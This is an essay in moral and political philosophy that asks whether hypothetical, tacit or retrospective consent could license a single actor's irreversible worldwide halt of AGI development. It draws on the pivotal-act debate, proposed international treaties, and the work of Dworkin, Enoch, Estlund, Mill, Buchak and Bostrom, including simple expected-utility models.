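# Hypothetical, tacit and retrospective consent to irreversible world-altering action

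## Halting AGI without permission, and what consent is

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. People normally give it before or during the act. When nobody asked in time, defenders of the act often offer a substitute. They may argue that the people affected would have agreed (hypothetical consent), that their silence amounted to agreement (tacit consent), or that they approved afterwards (retrospective consent). Doctors use the first argument for unconscious patients, and defenders of governments, revolutions and wars have at various times used all three.

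Such arguments are hardest to check when an act is irreversible and affects everyone. The debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, has produced such a case. Some researchers expect the first AGI systems to kill everyone if companies build them with present methods. A few of them have asked what a single actor could do to stop anyone from building one.

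### The decisive halt and the pivotal act

A "decisive halt" is a hypothetical case in which one actor stops AGI development worldwide, without prior authorization and in a way that others would find hard to reverse. The actor might be a company, a government or a small alliance, and the method makes no difference to the question of consent. The case leaves open whether the actor was right about the danger of AGI. The halt affects engineers whose work ends, patients who had hoped for cures, states that had counted on AGI for their security, and billions of people who had never thought about it. None of them gave permission, though all of them may owe the actor their lives if the danger was real.

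The idea comes from what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, a deliberate action by one actor that ends the danger of anyone building catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity would need one. He reasoned that restraint by the leading developer only buys time, because the chips that run AI are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, he argued, five other actors would be able to as well. Building a weak, safe AI would not help, because somebody else would build a stronger one. He concluded that the first developer to build AGI must use it for some very large task that stops the others.

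Yudkowsky's stock example was "burn all GPUs" (the processors on which AI runs), though he immediately added that he did not advocate it. He meant it as a mild overestimate of the power needed, and he chose it because every known candidate lay outside what respectable politics would discuss. A gentler candidate, an AGI that produced fast-thinking digital copies of good researchers who could work out how to make AI safe, might also change the situation enough to count. The argument for such acts is based on time and capability, not permission. If it is correct, it establishes that somebody has to act, but not that anybody has allowed it.

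Andrew Critch, another researcher in the field, criticised the idea of a pivotal act in two essays of the same year. In the first, written before Yudkowsky's list appeared, he argued that merely intending such an act does harm. A laboratory that plans to disable everyone else's hardware frightens its rivals, who then hurry to carry out their own pivotal act. It also has to hire people willing to violate property rights and borders for the greater good, and its chief executive would have reason to be nervous about them.

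In his second essay, a direct reply to Yudkowsky, Critch granted that humanity may well need to turn onto a safer path, but argued that several states and companies could each carry out part of the change, so no single institution would have to impose it. He called this a pivotal process and admitted that the coordination would be very hard. His example was a worldwide defence that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control it and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers.

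That question bears on consent as much as on safety. Each institution in a distributed process can refuse its own part, an option nobody has in a decisive halt. But fifty governments acting together can still coerce another government, and they can all act without their citizens' consent. Some people who took pivotal acts seriously at least wanted them to settle as little else as possible, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote of leaving no fingerprints on the future.

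### From one actor to an agreement among states

Within two years MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with the pivotal act, had a different first objective, an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its 2024 strategy update dates the change to 2023. Until recently its staff had placed more hope in a technical solution, because the obstacles to a worldwide agreement seemed so obvious. Then they lost more of their hope in technical work, and after the release of ChatGPT the public and policymakers took the warnings better than staff had expected. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, was part of the same campaign. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call it a success if it helped bring about "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down", as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone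 builds it everyone dies researchers warn*.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compared several courses the world might take and judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all of them except an internationally agreed halt. One of the courses it judged too risky, in which countries hold each other back by sabotage and deterrence, comes fairly close to a decisive halt.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would halt progress before anyone reached an AGI able to automate AI research. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations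 (a measure of total computing work) and require its approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. The halt might last decades. The drafters concede that it would forgo useful AI and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

An agreement of this kind has government authorization, which a decisive halt lacks, but it does not eliminate the problem of consent. An executive council with two initial members would run the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to bring in reluctant states through benefits or sanctions, or else suppress their AI development enough.

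They also quote a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories made public approval a condition for building superintelligence, but not for stopping it. A defender of a decisive halt could borrow this point and argue that the halt keeps open a question the builders were about to close without asking anyone. That is a fair complaint against the builders, but it does not show that humanity has consented to the halt.

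Appeals to governments multiplied during 2026, but their demands differed widely. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requests American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In September, Miotti (2026) called for an outright ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The same week, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to that week's UN meetings, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks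 worldwide*, 2026). These campaigners therefore do not want a single actor to halt AGI. Such a halt is a useful test case because it has no authorization at all, so anyone who claims that humanity consents to it has to find that consent elsewhere.

### What consent does

Hurtig (2020), in *Consent and Normativity*, describes the standard view of consent and then attacks it. On this view, A's valid consent permits B to do something to A that B otherwise may not do. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this "moral magic". The consent covers only what A agreed to, so someone who lends a hammer for carpentry has not consented to its use as a weapon.

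Theorists broadly accept three conditions for valid consent. The person must be competent, which rules out small children and people who are seriously drunk or in agony. She must know the facts that matter, including the act's purpose and risks. And she must agree voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), adds that she must intend to give consent, and that consent cannot bind her to some things, such as becoming a slave. Voluntariness also requires a real chance to refuse, which she doesn't have if she is asked only when refusing can no longer change the outcome.

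A decisive halt fails most of these conditions. Nearly all adults are competent to consent, but they cannot know the relevant facts about a plan nobody has told them about, they cannot intend to permit it, and by the time they hear of it, refusing changes nothing.

A large majority in favour would not supply the missing consent. Simmons considers whether a majority or a society's founders can consent on an individual's behalf, and he finds personal consent far more convincing. A majority's authority over someone seems to depend on that person's earlier agreement to majority rule, and nobody could have authorized our ancestors to agree for us. If seven people in ten had voted for a halt, the actor could claim a strong democratic mandate, but not the consent of the other three.

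Philosophers also disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. Hurtig imagines two friends who can reach each other only by post. One writes to ask if he can stay with the other, who reads the letter on Monday and writes back that he is welcome. The reply arrives on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks the consent occurs on Monday, while John Kleinig, who defends the communicative view, would apparently have to place it on Wednesday. If Hurtig is right, somebody who had privately agreed to a halt before it happened might have consented to it, although the actor could hardly have known. On either view, a person who never considered the matter has not consented.

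Hurtig believes that the magic of consent is an illusion. On his view, a man who agrees to a large facial tattoo that will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent cannot validly consent to it. Either he does not see that the reasons weigh against it, and so lacks knowledge, or he sees this and agrees anyway, which makes him irrational and so not competent. Valid consent would then be possible only where the act was already a good idea, so it would change nothing. This sets a very high bar for competence. Most people think a sane adult's consent can be valid even when the decision is bad. Hurtig still thinks societies have excellent reason to require consent, because people have limited altruism and knowledge, and the requirement protects others from their mistakes. Such a rule should restrain, for example, an actor who is sure that it alone can save the world.

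### Approving of an act without having permitted it

A man comes home after a month abroad and finds that his neighbour has felled a diseased oak in his garden. He may think the tree had to go (endorsement), be glad that someone spared him the expense (gratitude), or simply get used to the stump (acceptance). He can feel all of this and still consistently say that the neighbour should have asked. Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes, distinguishes agreeing *to* something, which is consent, from agreeing *with* it, which a person can do without consenting. A person can also consent to something without agreeing with it, as when a landlord lets a tenant paint the kitchen orange but thinks the result ugly.

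Justification is also separate from consent. If the oak was about to fall on a school, the neighbour was right to cut it down, and the owner's opinion has little to do with why. But great benefits do not always make up for missing consent. Hurtig discusses a Jehovah's Witness who will die without a blood transfusion and refuses it on religious grounds. The transfusion would be quick, safe and almost free, but many people still think the doctor would be wrong to give it.

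A defender of a decisive halt can argue that it was right because it prevented extinction. That argument doesn't depend on consent and should be judged without it. If someone learns of the halt afterward and is delighted, her delight is evidence, perhaps good evidence, that the halt was worth doing, but not that anyone had her permission to do it.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that is certainly unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill holds that an officer, or anyone else, may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because a person is free when he can do as he wishes, and this man does not wish to fall into the water. Mill argues from what the man wants and does not mention consent. A reader could try to supply the missing permission as hypothetical, tacit or retrospective consent.

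One can claim that the man would have agreed if someone had asked him on the bank. The evidence is whatever shows what he wanted and believed at that moment, such as whether he was out for a stroll, whether he knew about the rotten planks, and whether his child was calling from the far side. The claim can be true even if he never said a word. David Enoch has explained its moral force through two values within autonomy.

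One can claim instead that the man consented by not objecting. The evidence is then what he did while the officer held his arm, which a bystander could report. But silence means agreement only in the right setting. Simmons requires a clear choice and no coercion, so it matters whether the man understood what was happening and could have protested or pulled away. A man grabbed from behind by a stranger is usually too startled to do either.

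Or one can point out that he says afterwards that he does not mind. By then he may have watched the bridge collapse, or learned that the officer is his landlord and become reluctant to complain. Eric Chwang has defended the view that words spoken after the act can be real consent, though others would call them forgiveness.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A father whose child is on the far bank might have refused if asked, but said nothing out of shock and been grateful the next day when he learned the child was safe. Another man would have agreed at once if he had known about the planks, but he mistakes the officer for a robber, fights him, and never forgives him for tearing his coat. Later gratitude is some evidence that a person would have agreed, provided that nothing since the seizure has changed what he wants.

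Mill narrows the permission in his next sentence. Where there is "only a danger of mischief" and no certainty, the man alone can judge whether his errand is worth the risk. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. By this standard a decisive halt is a doubtful case. *AGI Ruin* treats catastrophe as nearly certain on the present course, but Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, which in Mill's terms is a danger and not a certainty. MIRI has also spent years warning people, so it is hard to maintain that there is no time to warn anyone.

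A defender of the halt has a good answer to part of this. Mill's rule of warning and letting go protects people who risk their own lives, whereas the builders of AGI are risking everyone else's too. Mill allows even a private person to stop someone who is evidently preparing a crime, and that doesn't require the builders' consent. But a halt also decides the matter for everyone who isn't building AGI, which is most people. Some of them would have begged for a halt, and others, such as a patient whom only new medicine could save, might gladly have accepted a 10% risk. Mill also warned that the power to prevent crimes is far easier to abuse than the power to punish them, since almost any freedom can be represented as making some offence easier.

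The officer also lets the man go, after which the man can ask for an explanation, lodge a complaint, and come back in the morning if he still wants to cross. A decisive halt to AGI is by definition hard to reverse, and the people who object to it may never have those options.

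## Hypothetical consent: what people would agree to

Nearly everyone wants to go on living, so nearly everyone might have agreed to a halt that kept them alive. Philosophers have two well-known reasons for doubting that this hypothetical agreement would give anyone permission to impose the halt.

### An agreement nobody made

John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people ignorant of their own talents and tastes would agree to them. Ronald Dworkin criticised this argument in *The Original Position* (1973). He pointed out that an actual contract is itself a reason to hold people to it, even if one of them misjudged his own interests. A hypothetical contract provides no such reason, because "it is no contract at all".

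Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in. The other refuses because he knows he is about to win. Perhaps he would have accepted a rule that such hands be thrown in if somebody had raised it before the game. Dworkin thinks that appealing to this imagined agreement is a roundabout way of saying that the rule is so fair and sensible that only a player with money at stake would reject it. If the player can answer that argument, he doesn't also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed. An investor in an AI company who objects to a halt is in much the same position. Perhaps he would have supported a halt before he bought the shares, which makes his objection look self-interested, but he has still not agreed to one.

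The timing of hypothetical consent also matters. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Dworkin denies that a court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, a woman who would have welcomed a halt in the spring may fall ill in the summer and come to hope for medicines that AGI might discover. Her earlier willingness would not settle whether others may impose a halt on her in the autumn.

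Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion. The man's likely agreement helps to justify the transfusion, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it and he condemns the doctor. He was already inclined toward treatment when the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) restates the objection in terms of powers. An owner has the power to let other people use her property, but a power has an effect only when it is exercised. On this version of the objection, the fact that she would have exercised it doesn't give anyone permission, just as water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help a thirsty person.

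### The Transitivity Argument

The other objection is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. The unconscious patient would have agreed because she wants to live, fears death, and cares about people and projects. Those already seem to be good reasons to give her a blood transfusion. Many philosophers had made this point before Enoch turned it into an explicit argument. He uses "Normative Upshot" for whatever hypothetical consent might establish, such as permission to give the transfusion, and "Underlying Reasons" for whatever would have led the person to agree.

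1. The Normative Upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would give that consent in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
3. The in-virtue-of relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
5. Therefore, hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the Normative Upshot.

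The same reasoning applies to a decisive halt. Its defender says that the halt is permissible because people would have agreed to it, and that they would have agreed because it prevents extinction. But then preventing extinction is what makes the halt permissible, and the defender could drop the claim about agreement without weakening the case.

Premise 2 is hard to reject, because rejecting it would mean that the person would agree for no reason. We ask what she would say if she were awake, informed or rational because she would then respond better to the reasons. Premise 3 is a little weaker, because "in virtue of" can describe a cause or a justification. A patient's motives might cause her to agree without being good reasons for the treatment. But Enoch does not think this ambiguity helps when the claim is that someone would have agreed if rational, since the reasons are then justifying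 ones throughout.

Even if the argument works, hypothetical consent can still be evidence that an action is right. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do can take the answer as a guide to what is right without believing that Jesus's choice makes it right. Similarly, if billions of people would agree to a halt, that may be a sign that halting is a good idea. But Enoch wants hypothetical consent to be more than evidence, because actual consent usually is.

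His own reply accepts the argument up to step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. To explain some biological fact, a scientist may need to know only that the substance dissolves, not which structure is responsible. Solubility therefore helps explain the fact even though it depends on physics. Likewise, the unconscious patient might have agreed out of fear of death, obedience to doctors, duty to her family, or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed whichever it was, and may not proceed if she would have refused, then the fact that she would have agreed matters regardless of her reasons.

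Appeals to hypothetical consent work better for some conditions than for others. "If she had been conscious" leaves the patient's own outlook unchanged, but a speaker who says "if he had been rational" may decide which reasons are good and then attribute them to him. The claim that people would accept a halt if they understood AGI can easily shift from the first kind of condition to the second, if "understood" comes to mean accepting the actor's conclusions rather than knowing the facts.

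Enoch combines the two objections with a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In will-based theories, consent shows that a person's will is engaged in the right way, so hypothetical consent seems too weak, since it shows only that her will would have been engaged. In reason-based theories, consent shows that she has the right sort of reasons, so hypothetical consent seems unnecessary, since those reasons can justify the action on their own. A successful defence of hypothetical consent has to connect what a person would have agreed to with something already true of her will, as Dworkin did for the bleeding man.

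### The Christian Scientist and the man afraid of needles

Enoch looks for that connection by considering five patients who need a transfusion. One is unconscious and would happily have agreed. Two are awake and refuse, a Christian Scientist because of her religion and a man because he is terrified of needles. The last two are like the two who refuse, except that they arrive unconscious.

He thinks a doctor may treat the patient who would have agreed and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other cases, but he is confident that giving blood to the Christian Scientist is more troubling than giving it to the man who fears needles, whether or not they are awake.

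This difference is hard to explain by what they would say if awake, since neither would agree. Rationality doesn't explain it, because we can suppose that both would drop their objections if they were fully rational. Later feelings don't explain it either. Suppose the Christian Scientist's religion forbids her to accept blood but does not treat having received it as a misfortune, so she is perfectly happy afterwards. Enoch thinks it was still worse to override her.

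Enoch explains this by the depth of the commitment. The anxious man may regard his fear as an affliction and wish he were rid of it. The Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does. Enoch borrows from Harry Frankfurt, who analysed this kind of endorsement in terms of higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. On this account, overriding the woman is an assault on her self, while overriding the man frustrates a wish he may disown.

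Her commitments matter even though she hasn't spoken, because they don't lapse when she loses consciousness. Part of autonomy is directing one's own life, and other people can interfere with that even while one is unconscious. The doctor has to respect her commitment because it is hers, even if he thinks that Christian Science is false and gives no one a good reason to refuse blood. He would have to respect a Jehovah's Witness's commitment for the same reason.

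One might reply that hypothetical consent now adds nothing to the commitments. Enoch tests this with a weak-willed Christian Scientist, a sincere believer who would have lost his nerve and asked for blood if he had been awake. His deep commitment counts against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch does not know what the doctor should do. But the case seems to him different both from that of a firm believer and from that of somebody with no objection to blood, so he concludes that both considerations carry some weight. This conclusion relies heavily on an intuition about an unusual patient. Little depends on it in most cases, though, because the two accounts usually agree, and Enoch is tempted to say that he no longer cares which one is right.

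### Who has the final say

Enoch's daughter worries about his health, and at dinner she sometimes won't pass him the salt when he asks. He appreciates her concern. But if he insists that it is his body and his life, and she still refuses, she violates his autonomy. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but she has taken over a decision on which he should have the final say.

Enoch distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say, from nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. He argues that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why consent was wanted. Knowing what a person would have agreed to can sometimes be enough if the purpose was to avoid treating her in ways that go against her deep commitments, but not if it was to give her the final say. For example, when Enoch has asked for the salt, it is irrelevant that he would have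 decided differently under other conditions.

In the plainest case, if someone has refused sex, no claim about what she would have said under other conditions makes it permissible to go ahead. Enoch allows that sovereignty leaves some room for interpretation. A musician who corrects an obvious slip in a composer's score may be respecting her authority over the piece. But if she insists that the note is right, he cannot change it and claim to be following her decision.

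Enoch thinks people care about both values in politics, but he is especially confident that they care about sovereignty. He imagines a dictatorship that governs in line with everybody's deep commitments but gives nobody a say. Respecting those commitments counts in its favour, but it is still a dictatorship. He therefore calls hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate political authority "hopeless".

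Enoch alone can decide what he has for dinner, but no individual has ever had that power over whether the world builds AGI, so a halt cannot take it from anyone. A halt can still take away people's share in the decision, which they can have through a vote, a court case, or a government that represents them. Similarly, an election official may not fill in the ballots of people who stayed at home, even if he knows exactly how they would have voted.

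*How nudging upsets autonomy*, a later paper that uses the same distinction, argues that a nudge can leave both sovereignty and nonalienation intact and still do harm, because people no longer achieve nonalienation through their own sovereignty. A benevolent halt would break that link far more thoroughly, because even if it gave people exactly the future they would have chosen, they would not have chosen it themselves.

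### When refusing would be wrong

The political philosopher David Estlund has a version of hypothetical consent that does not depend on predicting anyone's answer. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), he starts from the familiar point that defective consent, such as consent given under duress, has no effect. He then asks why a refusal should always take effect, however bad it is. He argues that if a person would be morally required to consent to someone's authority, she may be under that authority whether she consents or not. He calls this normative consent.

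In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If authority always required actual consent, he could escape hers by behaving despicably. Estlund finds that implausible and treats the refusal as null. Joe must obey even some mistaken orders, such as an order to fetch bandages when it would be wiser to look for water first.

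Estlund also answers the complaint that nobody was asked to consent. He argues that if a person would be bound whichever answer she gave, offering her the choice would make no moral difference, so failing to offer it makes none either. This argument could be very useful to someone who wants to halt AGI, because a laboratory whose next system may kill everyone arguably ought to accept the authority of a competent person who tells it to stop.

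But Estlund uses "authority" to mean only the moral power to require people to act by commanding them. A null refusal leaves Joe with a duty to obey, but it does not permit anyone to interfere with his body or property. If a man wrongly refuses to lend his car to a friend who has often lent him hers, she still may not take it. Estlund admits he has no settled criterion for which wrongful refusals are null. Still, an actor who disables other people's computers does more than issue commands, so normative consent, as Estlund presents it, does not cover such an act.

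Nicolas Frank, in *Against Normative Consent* (2016), objects that the idea faces a dilemma. Sometimes the duty to consent would only repeat a duty that people already have. Everyone must refrain from killing for pleasure, so it is pointless to require them to agree to refrain. In other cases the underlying duty leaves people a choice about how to fulfil it. Someone who has promised to lend each neighbour one of his tools every month must agree to lend something, but he need not agree to lend the hedge trimmer. Frank argues that the same applies to the law: either people already have a duty to obey it, or they can satisfy their duty to consent without agreeing to obey it.

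Both parts of the dilemma apply to AGI. If laboratories already have a duty not to gamble with everyone's lives, they are wrong to continue, and nobody needs a theory of consent to say so. If their duty is to help bring the danger under control, they might fulfil it by supporting a treaty, without having to accept whichever actor moved first. Frank's objection is less convincing where only one option exists, as may be the case for Joe in the wreckage. An actor who relied on normative consent would therefore have to show that no other arrangement could have worked.

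### People who could have answered

Most of the people a halt would affect are conscious and can form and express a view, and some of them would refuse. They most resemble the two conscious patients in Enoch's examples, and Enoch is unsure that a doctor may override even the one who is merely afraid of needles.

Hypothetical consent gives a defender of the halt some support. A mother who has never heard of AGI may have built her life around her children, and a halt that saved them would fit her deepest commitments. But a halt would go against the deepest commitments of a researcher who has spent thirty years trying to build a thinking machine and believes it is the best thing humanity could do. She resembles the Christian Scientist more than the man with the needle phobia. She may be dangerously wrong, and it may be right to stop her, but hypothetical consent would not justify it.

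Even people who favour a halt may object to being left out, as the owner of the felled oak could. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. To predict what such a person would agree to, one would have to ask whether she would accept a halt imposed without consulting her, not just whether she would vote for one.

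The actor may reply that there was no time to ask. Suppose it learns on a Friday that a rival will switch on a lethal system on Sunday. Nobody can consult eight billion people in a weekend, and if the actor waited, they would all die before they could decide. This seems a good answer for that weekend, because humanity is then nearly as unable to decide as the unconscious patient, and the actor can reasonably go by what people would want.

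This excuse doesn't last long, however. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient, but once she wakes up, the doctor must ask before giving her more. The emergency explains why nobody held a vote before the halt, but not why people should be unable to reverse it the following year. An actor would also probably need months or years to acquire the means to stop AGI worldwide, and in that time it could have asked the more general question of whether people wanted anyone to have this power in an emergency, and on what terms. Patients make similar decisions in advance when they write down which treatments they would refuse.

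The case is harder when there is time to ask but no safe way to do it. Asking publicly might warn rivals, who would then hurry or defend themselves. But if the actor keeps quiet because it expects certain people to refuse and resist, it cannot also claim that those people would have agreed, since its own expectation is evidence that they would not.

Other people might well accept secrecy for their own protection, as most citizens accept that the police do not announce a raid beforehand. But the police act under laws passed by a legislature, and a court can examine the raid afterwards. An actor that could not risk asking the public might still consult a closed session of a legislature, or several governments in confidence. Somebody other than the actor would then have had a chance to say no, although not everyone affected would have consented.

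## Can humanity's agreement to a halt be specified?

A defender of hypothetical consent who could answer every objection to it would still have to say what humanity supposedly agrees to. "Humanity would agree to a halt" is incomplete. The full claim would be something like "if these people knew these facts and judged them by these values, this many of them would choose a halt, carried out by this actor in this way, over this alternative." Somebody has to specify each of these terms, and different choices can change whether humanity would agree.

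### Filling in the blanks

Humanity most naturally means everyone alive, which includes infants and people with advanced dementia, who have no view about AGI. Leaving out children would make the remaining group older, with less time to wait for new medicines. If children are included, somebody must speak for them, and a parent may be more cautious for a child than for herself. People not yet born are even harder to include.

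Whether people would agree to a halt also depends on what they are told about the risk. A woman told that AGI will almost certainly kill her will probably want someone to stop it. If she is told the chance is 10%, she may ask what happens in the other 90% of cases. Experts disagree about the figure, so somebody has to decide which estimate people would hear. They must also decide whether people would judge by their current values or by those they would reach after years of reflection. A man who objects to AGI on religious grounds might drop the objection after long study, or hold it more firmly.

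Whether people would agree to a halt also depends on the alternative. Someone who prefers a decisive halt to an unrestrained race, but a treaty to either, might accept the halt if the alternative were the race and refuse it if a treaty were available. Halts also differ in scope and duration. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their proposed agreement would cover the whole world, let people keep the AI they already have, and last until developers could build superintelligence safely.

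A person who wants a world without AGI may still object if a particular company brought it about by wrecking data centres. An American who would welcome a halt run by her own government might dread one run by China's, and many Chinese citizens would feel the opposite.

Finally, a claim that humanity agrees to a halt has to specify how many people must agree. Among eight billion people somebody will always refuse, so unanimous agreement would be impossible. A two-thirds threshold would be easier to meet, but it would show majority support, not everyone's consent.

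### Two people who agree about the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that a person values life under a permanent halt at 1, a catastrophe that kills everyone at 0, and life after AGI succeeds at V. If developing AGI has probability p of causing the catastrophe, its expected utility to her is (1 − p)V, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If she maximises expected utility, she accepts the halt when (1 − p)V is less than 1.

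Suppose everyone agrees that p is 0.4. A contented young teacher thinks successful AGI would make her life 1.5 times as good, so her V is 1.5. Development is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to her, which is less than 1, so she accepts the halt. A man with a degenerative illness has a V of 5, so development is worth 3 to him and he refuses. They have the same information about AI and neither has made a mistake, so a public education campaign would not make them agree.

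The terms of the halt can reverse both answers. Suppose the teacher sees a one-in-five chance that whoever imposes the halt will become a tyrant, under whom her life would be worth 0.25. The halt is then worth 0.85 to her, less than the 0.9 she expects from development, and she refuses. Suppose instead that the halt is temporary and researchers will use the time to cut the risk to 0.1. If the sick man is sure to outlive the halt, waiting is worth about 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to him, and he accepts. If he has only an even chance of outliving it, waiting is worth at most 2.75, and he still refuses.

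### Choosing behind a veil

The choosers in Rawls's argument are behind a "veil of ignorance", so they do not know their own talents or tastes. John Harsanyi used a similar device, but he gave the choosers an equal chance of being each member of society and had them maximise expected utility. Rawls thought the choosers could not assign such probabilities, and had them pick the arrangement whose worst position is least bad, a rule called maximin.

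Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a rule between the two. She starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious person's r gives unlikely improvements a weight lower than their probability. One of Buchak's examples uses r(x) = x², which turns an 80% chance into a weight of 0.64 and a 30% chance into a weight of 0.09. Somebody with a dull job that has a utility of 4 is considering a start-up that might leave her with anything from 1 to 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would slightly prefer it. With the squared weights it is worth only about 3.1, so the cautious person keeps her job. Buchak thinks both choices can be rational.

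In the AGI example, the same r makes development worth (1 − p)²V. The table gives the probability of catastrophe above which each kind of chooser accepts the halt.

| Rule | V = 1.5 | V = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Buchak's rule with r(x) = x² | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.4 the sick man still refuses under Buchak's rule. Under maximin everyone accepts the halt, and would do so even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. Buchak describes a person who never drives because she might have an accident, and calls such caution coherent but unreasonable. The maximin result also assumes that life under a halt has the same value for everyone. A chooser behind the veil might turn out to be a patient who will die next month unless AGI produces a cure. The worst outcome is then an early death with or without the halt, so maximin no longer clearly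 favours either option.

People behind the veil can reach an agreement that real people would not. Suppose half of humanity resembles the teacher and half the sick man, with p still at 0.4 and everyone's values measured on one scale. Harsanyi's chooser averages the two values of V, finds development worth 1.95, and rejects the halt. He would narrowly reject it even if 95% of people resembled the teacher and would therefore accept it. With r(x) = x², development is worth about 0.86 in the half-and-half population, so a chooser who follows Buchak's rule accepts the halt. This extends the rule, which Buchak applies only to policies whose results are certain. Everyone behind the veil agrees because no one there knows anything that distinguishes them from the others, and what they agree on depends on the rule the philosopher gave them.

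Buchak adopts Harsanyi's equal chances without arguing for them, and Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that her defence depends on that assumption. But Buchak also recommends that someone choosing for a stranger take the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, unless they know that the stranger's own attitude is different. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder. Heat will bring great relief if the cause is a spasm but intense pain if he has pulled a muscle, while ice is fairly safe in both cases. If you don't know which risks he would take, Buchak thinks you should choose ice, even if you learn that most people would gamble on heat.

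An actor who has consulted nobody might cite this principle in favour of a halt. It would justify some extra caution, but it covers only attitudes to risk. Buchak contrasts the shoulder case with buying ice cream for someone who may prefer chocolate or vanilla, where there is no default. The teacher and the sick man differ over how good life with AGI would be, which is closer to the ice cream case. The actor could also ask many people which risks they would take.

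### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now and considers how long and how well they would live. These assumptions often favour development. He compares people today to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as hoped might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

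His simplest model has the same form as the example above. People have on average 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. V is then 1,400 ÷ 40 = 35, and launching superintelligence at once gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, V would be 1.5, like the teacher's, and the limit would fall to 33%. Using the cautious r(x) = x² lowers the 97% limit only to 83%, so the high limit is mostly due to the 1,400 years.

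Average life expectancy can rise even if most people die. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would be worthwhile if the other three lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would say humanity had agreed to that. Bostrom doesn't treat the threshold as a policy recommendation, and he later adds complications.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, given that safety research can reduce the risk but people die during the delay. If the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months; if it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is a little over nine years. Some results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50% risk and no safety progress,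 for example, people should launch immediately if they value all future years equally, but never if they discount each later year by 3%. Learning more about AI could not settle which discount rate they should have.

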